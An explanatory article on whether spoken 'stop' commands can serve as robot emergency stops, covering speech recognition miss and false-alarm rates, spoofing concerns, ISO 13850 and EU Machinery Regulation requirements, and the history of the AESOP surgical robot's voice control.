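# Can spoken emergency stops for robots be trusted under noise and spoofing?

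## What a spoken stop is and how a robot hears it

A spoken stop is a voice command, usually the single word "stop", meant to halt a robot immediately. For example, a robot arm might pin a factory worker against a post, with the stop button three metres away and out of reach. The worker could still shout, and a robot with a microphone and suitable software could halt in response. It is harder to say whether anyone should rely on this when machines are running and other people are talking.

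On 21 July 1984, a hydraulic robot at a die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator between its rear end and a safety pole. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, the robot stalled against the man's body and kept pressing on his chest. The worker at the next station could not see him and went to look only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, then gave up on it and fetched another. The man died five days later. The report mentions no shout, and he may not have had the breath for one, so it is unclear whether a microphone would have saved him. In a milder case at a Tesla factory in 2021, a robot pinned an engineer, and fellow workers ran over and pressed the emergency stop button, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The engineer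 got free, but the rescue depended on other people being close by.

Factories usually add spoken stops because operators may be far from the emergency button. Kiangala and Wang (2022), in *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot*, added a voice command to a factory's central controller for this reason, but warned against installing it as the only emergency stop. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency Stop System of Computer Vision Workstation Based on GMM-HMM and LSTM*, were thinking of operators with nobody nearby to help.

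Some people cannot press a stop button even when it is right beside them. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot with a stop button on its head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it. During the study, the arm touched the user's torso after a steering error, without injury. In a trial of an eye-controlled arm, reported in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a participant said the emergency stop was poorly positioned. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built a spoken stop for a wheelchair-mounted arm because such an arm moves towards the user's body and the user often cannot physically intervene.

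Robots already stop in several ways. An ordinary stop command pauses the robot as part of normal work. On the mobile factory robots described in MiR's *Types of stop*, someone presses Stop on the control panel and the moving parts keep their power. A protective stop is triggered automatically by a safeguard such as a laser scanner or light curtain. If a scanner caused the stop, MiR's robots start moving again on their own two seconds after the obstacle has gone. An emergency stop starts with a single human action, normally pressing a red button, and holds until someone resets it. On the arms described in Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, an emergency stop brings the arm to a controlled halt and then removes drive power, whereas a protective stop leaves the power on.

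The emergency stop is not necessarily a robot's main protection. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the light curtain and the layout of the workspace provide most of the protection, and the emergency stop supplements them. The robot needs a manual reset after either the light curtain or the emergency stop halts it. Some builders of research prototypes call their voice command an "emergency stop", but the machine safety standards determine whether it qualifies as one.

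### From the shout to the brakes

A red button acts through a switch and some wiring. A shout has further to go.

A spoken stop depends first on the microphone, which can be too far away, under a cloth, next to a compressor, or dead. Because the robot keeps moving until it detects a stop command, a dead microphone leaves it running unless its designers have added a separate test that the microphone works. Engineers usually wire an emergency stop button the opposite way, so that a broken wire stops the machine. The enabling switch on Universal Robots' hand-held controller has a similar logic: in manual operation the arm moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position, so it stops if the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic.

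Next, software tries to remove the background noise, which can make speech much easier to detect. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) played a smart speaker's activation phrase in a sound-isolated room against noise that was 15 decibels louder, such as a vacuum cleaner or a television. The detector missed 71.2% of the phrases when it used unprocessed audio from a microphone. It missed 2.8% after adaptive noise cancellation, which uses several microphones to suppress sound from the direction of the noise.

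On recordings from customers' own speakers, however, the cleaned signal alone missed 8.8%, slightly more than the 7.5% missed with the raw signal. This is probably because the method uses any sound from more than a second before the phrase as a guide to where the noise is, so it can suppress the voice of a person who has already been talking. In an emergency, that could be somebody who yells "hey, no, wait" for two seconds before getting to "stop". The best design in the study kept both signals, used a small network to set the weight of each, and missed 5.5%.

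The sound then goes to a program that looks for the stop word, which can be a keyword spotter or a speech recogniser. A keyword spotter is a small program that runs all the time and listens for one or a few fixed words. The basic spotter in Saladukha and colleagues' study has about 750,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and updates its estimate of the probability that the word was spoken every hundredth of a second. A speech recogniser is usually much larger and turns any speech into text, which another program then searches for the command.

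*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), about an arm that builds a cube puzzle, describes the recogniser route in full. The system discards sound below a loudness cut-off, sends the rest in one-second pieces to OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, and compares the text with a short list of Korean commands, including "meomchwo" for stop. It acts only if the confidence score exceeds 0.9 and the text is within two single-character changes of the command. The system could miss a stop command if the speaker's cry is too faint to pass the cut-off or the word straddles two pieces. The tolerance for misspelling may also be too generous. The stop word is two syllable blocks long in Korean script, so if the system counts blocks, any other two-block word would pass that test.

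Even with enough computing power, a recogniser can be slow if it waits for the speaker to finish. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people gave spoken corrections to an assistive robot during tasks such as scratching an arm, and the robot paused only after the user had finished speaking and the software had passed on the whole utterance. That delay is acceptable when someone asks the robot to scratch a little higher, but it is a problem for a stop command because every word after "stop" makes it longer.

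Some voice systems add speaker verification, which checks whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person, or a spoofing detector, which tries to tell live speech from spoofed speech. Spoofing means presenting a recorded, synthetic or otherwise artificial signal as a live speaker. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) analyses a system that runs a spoofing detector before speaker verification, so that only live speech from the right person should get through. The spoofing detector can mistake a live shout for a recording, and verification can wrongly reject the enrolled person. Verification is also designed to reject everyone else, including a visitor who shouts "stop" after seeing the robot's arm hit somebody.

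The last parts of the chain are the robot's controller and its brakes. In Xiao and Cossovich's design, ordinary requests go to a language model in the cloud and then through a rule-based checker before the arm moves. For a stop, a detector on a local laptop signals the arm's controller directly, so a slow network or a language model error cannot delay it. The signal can still get lost, so the robot in the humanoid study stands still whenever communication with its safety system fails. This gives that one link some of the red button's fail-safe behavior.

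Even a stop that works perfectly leaves the arm where it is. In the 1984 case, the robot had already stalled, and the man needed someone to move it off him.

### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is a genuine stop command that the robot does not act on. A false stop is a halt that nobody present intended, for example because an actor in a film said "stop" or someone in the room said "shop". The speech literature calls these errors false rejects and false accepts.

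Each check that must approve a command adds another way for the robot to miss it. *t-DCF* (2018), which proposes a way to score spoofing detection and speaker verification together, counts two ways a genuine speaker can be rejected. The spoofing detector can reject them, or it can accept them and speaker verification can then reject them. Adding a keyword spotter in front creates a third. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 5% of genuine commands and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the commands get through and the robot misses about 14%. In practice the mistakes will probably overlap, since all three checks can fail on the same hoarse voice, and the total miss rate would then be between 5% and 14%. It cannot be lower than the miss rate of the worst check alone.

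Designers can also combine two detectors and accept the phrase if either one detects it. Saladukha and colleagues ran one detector on the raw sound and another on the cleaned sound. This raised false alarms at first, and the researchers had to search for new settings to lower them. With false alarms held equal, the pair missed 6.4% of phrases, compared with 7.5% for the single detector.

This setting is the detection threshold, the score above which a detector treats a sound as the command. The scores that follow are invented.

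| Sound | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop", clear voice | 0.95 | halt | halt | halt |
| "Stop", across the room | 0.88 | halt | halt | halt |
| "Stop", from behind a door | 0.81 | halt | halt | halt |
| "Stop", over a drill | 0.66 | halt | halt | missed stop |
| "Stop", hoarse and faint | 0.47 | halt | missed stop | missed stop |
| "Stop" in a film | 0.72 | false stop | false stop | no halt |
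| "Shop" in conversation | 0.52 | false stop | no halt | no halt |
| "Top shelf" | 0.33 | no halt | no halt | no halt |
| Dropped spanner | 0.21 | no halt | no halt | no halt |
| Fan | 0.08 | no halt | no halt | no halt |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.80 removes both false stops but adds two missed commands. At 0.60, the detector misses one in five genuine commands and accepts one in five other sounds, so both error rates are 20%, which is called the equal error rate. Researchers like this measure because it summarizes a detector in a single number, but a detector doesn't have to run at that threshold, and a different one is often preferable.

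In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) turned an existing speech recogniser into a word detector and tested it on 35 short English words. Its equal error rate was 6.67%. When they instead set the threshold beforehand on separate recordings, aiming for false accepts of 1% or less, the detector missed 11.84% of the words. A buyer who saw only the equal error rate would underestimate the misses at this second threshold by nearly half.

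A false-accept percentage is also hard to define for a microphone that is always on, because there is no natural number of attempts to divide by. Kim and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms per hour of continuous speech. A detector built from a smaller recogniser missed 4.51% of the "Hey Snips" phrases it was listening for and raised 0.47 false alarms an hour. One false alarm in every two hours of talk is a small annoyance in a smart speaker, but a spoken stop with the same error rate would halt a robot for no reason several times in a working day with a lot of talking.

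### A bank login and a stop command

Speaker verification suits a bank that lets customers log in by voice. If the bank accepts an impostor, somebody may lose their savings, whereas a real customer who is rejected can try again or type a password. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), a paper on speaker verification that resists spoofing, points out that the equal error rate does not account for how serious each error is or how common each kind of speaker is.

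ASVspoof, a standard benchmark for spoofing detectors, also assigns explicit costs to errors. *QBFF* (2026) reports that accepting one fake costs ten times as much as rejecting one genuine speaker, and *RAT* (2026) explains that fakes are rare but costly when they get through. The benchmark assumes that 5% of recordings are fake, so the total cost is 0.95 times the rate of rejected genuine speakers plus 0.50 times the rate of accepted fakes. A detector that often rejected genuine speakers would therefore still score badly.

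For a stop command, unlike for the bank, a wrong rejection is usually worse than a wrong acceptance. A false stop interrupts the work, and someone has to restart the robot. A missed stop leaves the arm moving, and the person under it may not get a second try. This ordering does not always hold, because some robots can do harm by halting. In the table, if each wrong acceptance carries a penalty of 10 and each wrong rejection a penalty of 1, the best of the three thresholds is 0.80, with a total penalty of 2. If the two penalties are swapped, the best threshold is 0.40, and the total penalty at 0.80 rises to 20.

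The two systems also differ in whom they should accept. A bank wants to accept only one voice per account, whereas anyone can press a red button, and at the Tesla factory it was colleagues who did. Xiao and Cossovich list caregivers' speech among the difficulties for their wheelchair arm, since the microphone picks it up as easily as the user's. That is a problem when the request is to fetch a cup, but the arm should respond when a caregiver shouts "stop". However, if it accepts that command from anyone, it will also accept a recording of anyone.

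None of this applies to the word that lets a robot move again. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that halts on "STOP" and stays halted until the user says "OKAY". People often say "okay" in conversation, and if the arm wrongly accepts one from nearby, it may start moving while somebody is still in its way. For that word, the bank's priority of avoiding false acceptances is the right one.

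## What machine safety rules require of an emergency stop

Most of the rules for what counts as an emergency stop are in *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually called ISO 13850. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Its definitions and general requirements do not mention speech. A spoken stop can meet several of the requirements, but it does not fit the definition of the device that triggers the stop.

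The 2015 text is the third edition. In April 2026, ISO's catalogue entry for *Safety of machinery* (2015) still listed it as the published version, with a periodical review under way since 15 October 2025. The review may leave the text unchanged or lead to a new edition.

### ISO 13850, clause by clause

An emergency stop must start with a single human action, and shouting one word qualifies. A design that requires a wake phrase first is more doubtful, because a frightened person then has to say two things correctly. For the arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, "STOP" works by itself, although ordinary commands must end with "execute" to take effect.

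The function must also be available and operational at all times. A running compressor doesn't affect a red button, but its noise may drown out any spoken command. It would be odd to call a voice stop available in that case, even if the microphone has power and the software works.

An emergency stop must override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode, without disabling other protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. Software can meet this requirement if the stop signal has its own route. Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair arm has a similar design, sending the stop signal directly to the arm's controller.

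The standard allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop uses the power to brake in a controlled way and cuts it once the machine is still. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes robot arms whose owners can choose either category, with category 1 as the default. A voice command that only pauses the robot's program fits neither category because it leaves the motors powered.

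Whichever stop category the designer picks, the stop must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before using it. Both are hard to guarantee for a robot that may fall over when it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that no machinery standard governs how legged robots stop.

Once triggered, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may work in the meantime, and the reset must not start the machine. The arm that waits for "OKAY" holds its stop, but an "okay" said in passing could reset it accidentally. If the arm also goes back to work on hearing the word, the reset starts the machine. ISO also requires the person to reset the stop by disengaging the emergency stop device, for example by twisting a latched button until it pops out, and a microphone has no latch to disengage.

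An emergency stop must complement other safeguards and never replace them. A spoken stop can meet this requirement with little trouble, as long as its builder keeps the fence or the light curtain. The requirement exists because somebody has to notice the danger before triggering the stop. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), staff of the sensor maker Sick quote an American standard, under which an emergency stop device "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard".

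A microphone, however well it works, does not meet ISO's 2015 definition of an emergency stop device, which is a "manually actuated control device used to initiate an emergency stop function". "Manually" cannot strictly mean by hand, since ISO accepts foot pedals. But a pedal has an actuator, which the standard describes as the part to which a person applies an external manual action, and speaking into a microphone involves no such action.

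The reset clause largely rules out a spoken emergency stop, because it presupposes a device that someone can disengage. This holds even though the emergency stop *function* has a separate definition that requires only a human action, which could arguably include speaking.

The specialists who answered Control Design did not quite agree about touchscreens, which raise a similar problem. The Sick staff ruled them out because an emergency stop has to force an electrical contact open mechanically and a touchscreen can lose power or be reprogrammed. Rebecca Stephenson of the engineering firm Gray Solutions thought they might be feasible, with compliance depending on factors such as reliability and ease of operation. Luiz Shida of the switch maker IDEC said a touch panel or remote control could not replace a required device, but he noted that ISO 13850 does not say the person must operate the device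 directly, so a remote function could be a supplementary way to trigger it. Under the present rules, a spoken stop probably has the best chance of being accepted as a supplement of this kind, with a shout triggering the same stop circuit as the button, which remains in place.

### A voice stop beside a pull cord

Students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the standard while building CoBorg, a wearable robot arm on a hiking backpack frame that takes two or three voice commands. *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation* (D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues) lists push buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as the valid emergency stop devices. The devices must be red and sit between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the level where people stand.

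A later slide quotes the clause on resetting wireless emergency stops. If a person holding the wireless device cannot see the whole area it controls, the machine needs an additional fixed reset control on or near it, so that someone checks that the reason for the stop is gone. The same slide shows the labels "Voice Stop" and "Pull Cord Stop" together. According to the next slide, the team replaced an awkward push button with a red emergency cord from a treadmill, which they describe as easy to identify and actuate.

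D'Ascoli and colleagues give no verdict on whether the voice stop complies. Ropes are on their list of valid devices, and voices are not.

### Broken parts and missed words

According to the Sick staff, ISO 13850 also requires an emergency stop circuit to reach at least performance level c. Performance levels, defined in ISO 13849, limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, which means not working when needed. Engineers calculate this rate from the expected lifetimes of the circuit's parts, whether those parts have duplicates, and how many of its own faults the circuit can detect.

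| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in roughly (running day and night) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

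Doosan Robotics rates its emergency stop at level e, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 4,000 years of continuous running. The circuit belongs to the top design category, in which two channels check each other and a single fault cannot disable the stop. The company rates its protective stop at level d, with one dangerous failure in about 290 years.

Hourly rates suit safety functions that a machine uses often. For functions needed less than once a year, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the probability that the function fails when needed. The least strict band, safety integrity level 1, runs from 1 failure in 10 uses to 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

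A recogniser that misses 5% of stop commands shouldn't be rated level 1 on that basis, even though its miss rate seems to fall within that level. The calculation behind these ratings counts random hardware faults, such as a contact that welds itself shut or a transistor that burns out. The recogniser misses commands because its design isn't accurate enough, even when all its hardware works. IEC 61508 deals with design flaws separately, through rules on how engineers specify, build and test the system.

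Better hardware would barely reduce how often a shouted stop fails, because almost none of the failures come from hardware. Suppose a fault in Doosan's stop could stay hidden until a yearly test. At a random moment in the year, the chance that the stop is already broken is roughly half of 8,760 hours times 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about 1 in 8,000. If the recogniser, which misses 5% of shouts, ran on hardware this reliable, the chance that a shout fails to stop the robot would be 5.01%.

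Random faults and missed commands also need different remedies. Duplicating a circuit works well against random faults because two channels seldom break in the same hour, but two copies of one recogniser will both miss the same hoarse voice. Shouting again would cut the misses from 5% to 0.25% if the second attempt were independent of the first, but the noise that drowned out the first "stop" usually continues a second later. The 5% is also an average over the people and rooms in a test, so the rate might be 1% for one worker and 40% for another, whereas a button works the same way whoever presses it.

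Doosan's figure is also incomplete because it applies only once somebody has pressed the switch. If the person in danger can reach a button in 70% of emergencies (an invented number) and can only shout in the rest, a robot with only a button keeps moving in 30% of emergencies. Adding a recogniser that misses 5% of shouts reduces this to 1.5%. The real benefit would be smaller, because someone too far from the button may also be too far from the microphone or too breathless to shout. Still, a recogniser far too unreliable to replace the button could be well worth adding alongside it.

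### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. European Union law changes on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006.

Its section on emergency stops does not contain the phrase "manually actuated". It requires machines to have one or more emergency stop devices with "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible control devices". The stop must last until someone deliberately disengages the device, and disengaging it may only permit a restart, not cause one. As in ISO 13850, the emergency stop must be available at all times and is a backup to other safeguards. A spoken stop is quick to use, but it has no visible control device, and a microphone has the problem already described with being engaged and disengaged. A manufacturer who relied on a spoken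 stop alone would struggle to show that the machine meets these requirements. If the machine also had a red emergency stop button, the button would meet them, but the voice system would still have to satisfy the rules for control systems.

The regulation mentions speech elsewhere, in its ergonomics requirements. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" should respond to people adequately, for example verbally, but this requirement is not linked to stopping. The provision on protective equipment is more useful for spoken stops. Designers must take account of how an operator's protective equipment limits them, which would include a respirator that muffles the voice.

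Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. Researchers have published attacks on voice interfaces for years, so a manufacturer could hardly call such attacks unforeseeable. A fake "okay", or a noise that drowns out a real "stop", would usually be more dangerous than a fake "stop". A separate section requires protection of safety-critical software and data against corruption and covers hazards from connected devices. The clause on malicious attempts probably fits a loudspeaker attack better, because the loudspeaker isn't connected to the robot and doesn't change its software.

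The regulation also sets special conformity assessment procedures for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. It is unclear whether these procedures cover an ordinary keyword spotter. Engineers train it by machine learning, but many spotters stay fixed after leaving the factory, and none of the 38 definitions in Article 3 covers "self-evolving". A spotter that keeps adapting to its owner's voice more clearly falls under them. It would also be subject to a rule that forbids machines to change their own settings where this could create a hazard. The rule is meant to prevent changes such as a spotter raising its own detection threshold after a few false stops.

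In July 2026 the EU amended the Machinery Regulation through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in that regulation and no longer in the EU's AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, the German commission for workplace safety and standardization. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add these requirements to the regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, confirms that the regulation's start date is still 20 January 2027 and reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist under it yet. A company that wants to sell an emergency stop that uses machine learning in 2027 may therefore have to meet the general requirements with little official detail on what they mean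 for speech, although it can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act where these exist.

The regulation does not cover machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it will not apply to some of the prototypes whose builders call a voice command an "emergency stop". It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover.

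### Robots at home

No single standard covers every robot used in the home. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope to service robots in general, at home and at work, but drops the requirements for carrying people. It excludes toys, medical devices and cleaning robots that have their own standards. The final text, under the same title, had reached the approval stage by June 2026.

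The 2024 draft has clauses on robot stopping, unauthorized use and cyber security, but none of its clause headings mentions voice. It defines a manual control device as a "human operated device connected into the control circuit", a definition a microphone might just meet. But it also lists ISO 13850:2015 as an indispensable reference, and that standard calls for a "manually actuated" device. A standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one where they differ, so the committee could make an exception for voice.

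The American standard UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Its publisher, ULSE, writes in *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) that it is for robots used by or near general consumers, in places such as restaurants, grocery stores and banks. The scope in ULSE's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) does not mention voice. It excludes toys, battery-operated robot vacuums, and robots that treat, steady or move people in hospitals, care facilities or homes. UL 3300 may therefore not cover the robots used by some people who cannot press a button, who are among those with the most reason to want a spoken stop. ISO 13482 would not cover those robots either if they count as medical devices.

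### Rules written for buttons

These rules may describe buttons because buttons were what engineers had when they wrote them. The wording has already loosened slightly. Shida told Control Design that the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 listed a "mushroom-type push button", while the 2015 edition accepts any push button that the palm of a hand can easily press. Safety standards have also long covered devices that nobody touches. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft from the international electrical standards body, covers how to design and test non-contact equipment that detects people, such as light curtains. Another draft with the same main title, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers safety-related sensors that protect people and emphasizes systematic capability, which is roughly how far one can trust the design itself. Systematic capability is more relevant to the problem of the missed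 5% than any hourly failure rate is.

The objection is right about the word "manually", but deleting it would not establish how well a spoken stop must perform. The light curtain is also an imperfect model, because the machine stops if a lamp in the curtain fails but keeps running if a microphone fails. A revised standard would have to specify how often the system tests its microphones and what share of faults the test must detect.

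It would also have to set a limit on missed stops per genuine command, measured at stated distances and noise levels with people who shout, have an accent or a speech impairment, or wear a respirator. The limit should apply to the group with the highest miss rate, since an average would hide that group's results. Proving a low miss rate for every group would take many trials. Delay also needs a limit, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another half metre for each second the software spends on recognition. False stops per hour need one too, because workers tend to switch off a safety device that keeps interrupting them. Testers would also have to play recordings and synthetic voices to the system, and try to drown out real commands.

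The reset could escape most of this testing if it stayed on a physical control, as the present text already requires.

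## AESOP, a surgical robot that obeyed the spoken word stop

By the end of 1996, hospitals could buy a robot arm that halted when a surgeon said "stop". AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning) attaches to the operating table and holds a laparoscope, a camera tube that lets the surgeon see inside the abdomen through a small cut. Normally an assistant holds the tube and moves it on request. In *Robotically assisted laparoscopic surgery*, Sackier and Wang (1994) wrote that under high magnification even the tremor from a heartbeat can make the surgical team nauseous. Wang had founded Computer Motion, which made AESOP.

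The first AESOP had no voice control. Surgeons steered it with a hand control or a foot pedal, and pressing the pedal harder moved the arm faster, up to 3 inches (7.6 centimetres) per second. The arm presumably stopped when the surgeon's foot came off the pedal, so it needed no stop command.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a voice-controlled version of AESOP on 3 May 1996, according to The Gray Sheet's *Computer Motion plans third quarter launch for voice-controlled surgical robot* (1996). Computer Motion (1996) launched it that October as AESOP 2000 and called it the first FDA-cleared surgical robot that could understand voice commands. The clearance is weak evidence of how well the robot understood them, because the company's summary for the FDA, which Innolitics reproduces online, gives no error rate for the recogniser. The summary lists the safety standards the arm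 was built to meet, and in it the company presents the device as comparable to the original AESOP, with one more way of giving commands.

The recogniser was "speaker dependent", so each surgeon had to train it. In the version tested in *Laparoscopic visual field* (Allaf, Jackman and colleagues, 1998), the surgeon said 23 words six times each into a microphone, and the robot used a card with these recordings to recognise that surgeon's commands. Akira (2003), in *内視鏡手術支援ロボットは人間を超えられるか？* ("Can endoscopic surgery robots surpass humans?"), writes that AESOP responded only to the surgeon whose card was in the machine. An assistant who saw the camera heading for the liver therefore probably could not have stopped it by shouting "stop".

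### Three words to move, one to stop

The patent on AESOP's voice control, *Speech interface for an automated endoscopic system*, stems from an application filed in September 1994. It describes a program that checks the surgeon's words in order. To prevent accidental commands, the program ignores anything that doesn't start with the robot's name. Next comes a word such as "move", "step" or "save", and a movement also needs a direction, as in "AESOP move left". However, "stop" "may be an exception to this rule", in which case the arm halts on that word alone.

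The patent gives no reason for the exception, but a designer would have good reason to make stopping easier than moving. Surgeons talk throughout an operation, and "move it left a bit" may be meant for the person holding a clamp. If the arm obeyed that remark, it would move the camera inside the patient, whereas obeying a stray "stop" would only hold the camera still until the surgeon repeated a command.

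Saying "AESOP" before "stop" also takes time, perhaps half a second, during which an arm moving at the 1994 model's top speed would travel almost 4 centimetres. In a Japanese study of a later model, the recogniser got "AESOP" wrong 17.5% of the time. If it also missed 10% of stops (an invented figure) and the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, requiring the name would raise the share of missed stops to about 26%.

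The rule also helps when the recogniser mistakes one word for another. "Stop" sounds a lot like "step", which is one of the patent's command words. If the recogniser heard "stop" as "step", the program would ignore it because "AESOP" did not come first. The arm would keep moving, but it would not start a new command.

All this assumes that the robot is safe when still, as a camera holder usually is. The rule has lasted for such robots, and the 2025 arm that resumes on "OKAY" also follows it.

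AESOP's spoken stop was an ordinary stop command. The patent mentions only that the computer stops the arm's movement, not that it cuts motor power or holds the stop until someone resets it. The patent also describes a button on the foot pedal that switches between pedal and voice control, so that only one works at a time. A surgeon using the pedal would therefore have no spoken stop, which breaks the ISO 13850 requirement that an emergency stop work in every operating mode. The opposite setting is more worrying in practice, because a surgeon whose spoken "stop" went unheard would have to press the button before using the pedal. The 1994 model did, however, have a "disable" button that made the joints passive so that the surgeon could move the arm by hand.

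### Voice against a foot pedal

Allaf and colleagues had five surgeons steer the camera around a course inside a training box. The course resembled a small baseball diamond with four bases at different heights, and the surgeons had to stop with a cross hair entirely on each base. Each surgeon did five runs with the foot pedal and then five by voice, and repeated the exercise two weeks later.

On the first day, a run took an average of 97 seconds by voice and 43 seconds with the pedal. With practice, the voice time fell from 114 seconds on the first run to 81 on the fifth, and was still falling. The pedal time fell from 59 to 36 seconds over the same runs, levelling off after the third.

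In an average voice run, the robot missed or misinterpreted 4.8 commands. The researchers compared this with how often surgeons looked down to find the pedal, which was 1.4 times per run. The gap is smaller per minute because the voice runs lasted more than twice as long. The robot made one recognition error about every 20 seconds, while surgeons glanced at the pedal every 31 seconds. However, some of the extra time was probably spent repeating commands, so the per-minute comparison makes voice control look better than it was.

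The comparison was uneven in other ways. Three of the five surgeons had used the pedal in real operations about twice a week for six months, which favored the pedal. But the pedal runs always came first, so the surgeons knew the course better when they used their voices. Allaf and colleagues expect surgeons to glance down more often in real operations than in the test, because the camera often stays still for a while and the surgeon then has to find the pedal again. Two of the paper's authors were unpaid consultants to Computer Motion.

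Surgeons went past a base they meant to stop on 1.4 times per run with voice control and 3.2 times with the pedal. The voice control had two modes. In the continuous mode, the arm kept moving until the surgeon told it to stop. In the other, each command moved it a small fixed distance, and the surgeon repeated the command until the camera was in place. Allaf and colleagues suggest that moving in small steps, which is slow and precise, could explain both the longer times and the fewer overshoots with voice control, so the result may not be evidence for the spoken stop. They expected surgeons to get faster with more practice in the continuous mode, but possibly less accurate.

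A surgeon who moves the camera in steps never has to say "stop". There may therefore have been few overshoots partly because surgeons rarely relied on the word. The cause of the overshoots that did happen is also unclear, since the surgeon may have spoken too late, or the robot may have reacted slowly or missed the command.

Other camera robots of the time avoided the problem by stopping without a spoken command. On the FIPS Endoarm, a German prototype, each command moved the camera only 10 millimetres or 5 degrees, so the camera would stop even if the microphone failed. Surgeons had to repeat commands many times as a result. *A new remote-controlled endoscope positioning system for endoscopic solo surgery* (Buess, Arezzo and colleagues, 2000) compared the voice control with a small finger-operated joystick on a model abdomen. Positioning the instruments and camera took 6 minutes 14 seconds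 by voice and 4 minutes 28 seconds with the joystick. EndoAssist, a British robot, followed the surgeon's head movements, but only while the surgeon pressed a footswitch (Aiono, Gilbert and colleagues, 2002, *Controlled trial of the introduction of a robotic camera assistant*).

AESOP's continuous mode had neither protection. If the robot failed to recognize the word "stop", the arm kept moving until the surgeon repeated it or used another control, or until the arm reached a limit.

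### Misheard commands in Japanese operating rooms

The next model, AESOP 3000, received its clearance in December 1997, according to Computer Motion's *AESOP 3000 System 510(k) Summary* (1997). In *Effect of voice training for reducing misrecognition with use of AESOP3000* (2010), a Japanese team, Ishikawa, Mikoshiba and colleagues, measured how often it misrecognised individual words. They recorded new voice cards, changing the pronunciation and accent of seven English commands, and compared them with conventional cards in a series of 63 laparoscopic procedures, 26 of which used the new cards.

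| Command | Misrecognised, conventional card | Misrecognised, adapted pronunciation |
|---|---|---|
| "AESOP" | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| "Back" | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| "Up" | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| "In" | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| "Down" | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| "Right" | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| "Left" | 25.1% | 13.1% |

These errors add up when a command has several words. If mistakes on different words were unrelated, "AESOP move left" would have failed at least 38% of the time with the conventional card, even if the robot always recognised "move". The adapted pronunciation would have reduced this minimum to 21%.

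"Stop" is not among the seven words, and Allaf and colleagues counted recognition errors for all commands together, so neither study gives a rate of missed stops. An average over the other words would not be a reliable estimate, because the same robot misrecognised "left" almost six times as often as "right". A stop shouted in alarm might also sound quite different from the calm recordings on the surgeon's card. Buess and colleagues warned that recognition problems could cause confusion, especially "in stressful situations when control is critical".

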